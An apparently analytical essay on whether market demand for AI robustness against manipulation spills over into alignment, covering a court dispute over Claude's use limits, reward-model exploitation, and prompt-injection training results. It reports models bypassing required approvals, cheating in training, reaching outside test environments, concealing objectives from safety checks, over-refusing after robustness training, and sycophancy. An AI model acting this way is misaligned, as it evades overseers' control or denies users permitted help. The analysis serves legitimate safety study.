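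In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and the Pentagon could not be sure the model would perform when needed. Nobody had tricked Claude, although the law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product. The court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

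The Pentagon was therefore objecting to a model that did what its developer intended. Greater robustness would not have resolved the dispute and could have made it worse, because it is harder for anyone, including military officers, to persuade a robust model to exceed its developer's limits.

These limits protect people who were not parties to the contract, such as Americans whom the government might put under surveillance. The Pentagon, as the buyer, saw the limits as a defect and imposed a penalty much larger than a lost sale. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that didn't like the model could choose not to buy it. A bank can do no more than that, so the Pentagon is a poor guide to how hard ordinary buyers would push. But its decision may affect them, since Nolan reports that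 Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. On the other hand, limits on use may attract some buyers, if Ramp's economist was right about the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon agreement.

### Whether robustness also makes models easier to align

Banks might still pay for some wider safety without meaning to. The work they fund to stop manipulation could also make it easier to align models, which means getting them to pursue the aims their developers intended.

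*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the main theoretical reason to harden the helper models that developers use to train and check their main model against manipulation. One such helper, a *reward model*, scores the main model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. If the reward model has a weakness, training will tend to reinforce answers that exploit it. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets a top score. Someone reading a few answers would probably never see one, but a training run that tries 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of producing at least one, and will then reward the model for it. An AI overseer that judges another model's work has the same problem. Hardening these helpers would therefore make the training signal more reliable.

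FAR.AI considered the risk high for methods that depend on reward models or AI overseers, and lower for methods in which a model only imitates examples. But it did not conclude that more work on robustness was the best response. Many researchers were already working on it, with modest results, and FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about alignment methods that would still work if these helpers could be fooled. It also thought that a well-aligned main model might be exploitable without being dangerous. The bank pays for robustness in the main model, but this argument is mostly about the helpers, so the benefit comes only if the developer applies the same techniques to them.

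The best direct evidence comes from OpenAI. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to resolve conflicting instructions by putting the model's developer first, then the firm that builds the application, then the user, and finally any text from tools, such as a web page. The training tasks were deliberately simple, such as keeping a password secret, so that a short program could check every answer. An attacking model kept looking for messages that would make GPT-5 Mini break the rules.

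The training improved more than the skills in the tasks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| Tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe behaviour in sensitive conversations | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Share of answers preferred to those of an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
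| Score for style that users like | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The fall in unsafe behaviour is the spillover. The model became much better at handling harmful requests, even though none of the training tasks required it to judge whether a request was harmful. The last two rows suggest that users liked the new model slightly less, although its scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed.

Guo and colleagues also found that robustness training can easily lead to over-refusal. When they left out the tasks that penalised needless refusals, the model's average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its helpfulness score on sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A developer whose customers looked only at attack success rates would have chosen the less helpful model.

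The safety gain depended on a written safety policy in the trained model's instructions. Guo and colleagues think the model improved because harmful user requests conflict with that policy. The training made the model more obedient to whoever's instructions have the highest priority. This is useful if that party writes a good policy, but it does not give the model good aims of its own. The experiment did not test whether the model would deceive its developer or behave differently when nobody was checking.

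Other research applies one training method to both jailbreaks and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) treats both as cases where a prompt's wording changes an answer that should stay the same, and trains the model to answer as it would have without the misleading wording. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks by pairing 100 plainly harmful requests with disguised versions and training the model to refuse both. This work supports the claim that the same method can be used on different problems. It is weaker evidence that training against one problem also reduces another, because the jailbreak training used examples of jailbreaks. A developer whose customers complain only about jailbreaks would still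 have to decide to spend money on sycophancy. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) also warns that a model that is safer against one kind of attack can be more sycophantic in general conversation, though it gives no measurements.

A model that resists manipulation by outsiders can still do things its developer forbids. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1, though resistant to prompt injection, could still sometimes bypass the approvals it was supposed to wait for. The model did improve on its predecessor in other ways, such as cheating less often during training and being less likely to try to access resources outside its test environment. But Anthropic worked on these problems directly, so the improvement can't be credited to its work against manipulation.

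The results of Hermon and colleagues suggest another limit. A model that resists injections by discarding suspicious text has not learned to tell instructions from information. That skill is the most likely to help an overseer, because an overseer has to read the work of a model that may be trying to mislead it.

Customer demand may even draw developers' effort away from safety problems that customers can't see. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when someone has several tasks and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards for the measurable tasks can lead them to neglect the others. Suppose each researcher who works on prompt injection brings a developer $2 million a year in extra sales, while each one who works on detecting hidden aims adds no sales but prevents $5 million a year of expected harm to the public. A developer interested only in profit would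 assign all of them to prompt injection. Higher demand for robustness would help with hidden aims only if the developer spent some of the extra revenue on detecting them for reasons other than profit.

Hidden aims may also be getting harder to measure. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A bank can count the refunds its assistant wrongly paid out, but it has no similar way to detect hidden aims before they cause harm.
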